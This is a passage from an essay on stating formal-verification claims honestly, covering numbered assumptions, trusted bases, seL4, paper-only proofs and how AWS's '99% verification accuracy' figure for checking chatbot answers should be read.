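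Ho and colleagues also made the specifications easier to review. Where possible, they copied each standard line by line, even if a different form would have simplified the proofs. They then ran the specifications on official test cases.

Ho and colleagues' trusted base includes the Rust compiler, two tools that translate Rust into Lean, and descriptions of processor instructions that they copied from manufacturers' manuals. They exclude side channels, which are ways to learn a secret from effects such as how long a calculation takes. SymCrypt's developers separately test the compiled programs for such leaks. Ho and colleagues have also verified some experimental code, but they do not claim that it is ready for production.

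#### Numbered assumptions and seL4

*Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers, 2026) describes a program that allows or refuses web requests according to a table of rules. The paper numbers its assumptions from A1 to A9 and gives the status of each. A2, for instance, covers a short piece of unverified code that copies data into the positions where the verified code reads it. If the unverified code used a wrong position, the verified code would apply the rules correctly to the wrong data.

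Numbering the assumptions also makes it clear which ones each claim depends on. The theorem about the program's decisions depends on A1 to A6. The claim that no request can bypass the program also depends on A7 to A9, which concern seL4, the operating-system kernel that keeps the components apart. The kernel has about 10,000 lines of code and 480,000 lines of machine-checked proof.

That proof shows that seL4's code matches an abstract specification. Assumption A7 is that the specification captures what people want, and A8 is that the hardware works correctly. A9 concerns the difference between the verified kernel and the system the team ran. That system included unverified start-up code and device drivers, and it did not use the fully verified configuration of seL4. A company could truthfully advertise that its product "uses seL4, a formally verified kernel" and leave customers unaware of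 that difference.

Iammongkol and colleagues also separate two steps in their main argument. A solver checked that the generated C code enforces a set of constraints on the data, and a proof on paper shows that those constraints match the access policy. They list their 391 passed tests by category, and only seven of those tests ran the whole system.

Even this careful account is less precise in its shorter passages. A reader of the abstract could think that the solver proved both steps. An overview mentions nine core assumptions and three more for seL4, but the full table lists six core assumptions and three for seL4.

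#### What remains on paper

An appendix to *PerMIT* separates machine-checked theorems from paper proofs. Lean checked the main theorems for a single user. The theorems about communities that share memory, including all the probability calculations, have proofs only on paper.

The team reports in the appendix that it used Lean 4.31.0, so a reader can see that this version predates the kernel repairs of July 2026 and ask someone to recheck the proofs with a newer one. For now, outsiders have to request the files, which the team plans to release when it publishes the paper.

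### "Up to 99% verification accuracy"

AWS used this phrase in August 2025 to advertise Automated Reasoning checks, a service that checks a chatbot's answers against rules from a company's documents. The phrase covers both a logical step and a step that depends on a language model.

The model translates each answer from English into logical formulas. A solver then determines whether those formulas follow from the rules or contradict them. If the solver works correctly and reaches a result, that result is certain for the formulas it received, but the translation may be wrong. For example, if the model turns "refunds up to $500" into "refunds under $500", the solver can reach a correct conclusion about the wrong statement. A model also helps turn the company's documents into rules, so the rules can contain similar mistakes.

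The 99% therefore makes sense only as a test result for the whole process, not as the strength of a mathematical proof, and "up to" means that other results may have been lower. To interpret the figure, a customer needs to know which answers AWS tested, how many there were and what counted as accurate. If 990 of 1,000 answers are correct, a checker that accepts every answer is 99% accurate but misses all ten errors.

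A scoped version would give the number of wrong answers the service accepted and the number of correct answers it rejected, along with the total number of wrong and correct answers. It would describe the solver's guarantee separately, as covering the formulas but not the original English.

### Short claims with linked lists

Few customers will read a ten-row table before buying a payment service, and a company that opens with its exclusions may lose business to a competitor that advertises "formally verified". Qualifications also disappear easily, as they did with VIPER, where RSRE's own paper mentioned the unfinished proof but the advertising did not. Bhargavan writes of having to resist the temptation to oversimplify for a larger audience.

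The company can instead publish a short claim and link it to the full list. For the payments gatekeeper, it might write:

> Release 2.3 of our gatekeeper will not approve more than $1,000 in total, however many payments your agent requests, as long as you run only one copy and do not reset it. A machine-checked proof covers the approval rule, and we have tested the connection to your payment service. We list our assumptions and exclusions separately.

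The short claim has to be accurate for someone who never follows the link, so it should include any condition the customer has to meet, such as running only one copy. The dependence on Lean's compiler can go in the list, because most customers can't do anything about it. A headline such as "Your agent can't overspend" is inaccurate if the agent could pay through a web browser, even if the list includes that exception.

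The list also has to stay accurate. The company could generate part of the list automatically with each build, so that a skipped proof appears as skipped. This would prevent contradictions like the one between libcrux's status page and its build settings. People would still have to write the entries on exclusions and on who reviewed the specification.

The full list can be useful even if most customers ignore it. A buyer's engineer, an auditor or a competitor may read it closely and warn others about a weak assumption, as Cohn and Symbolic Software did after examining the formal work itself. Large buyers can also require the list before they buy, which would reduce the advantage of a competitor that publishes only a slogan.
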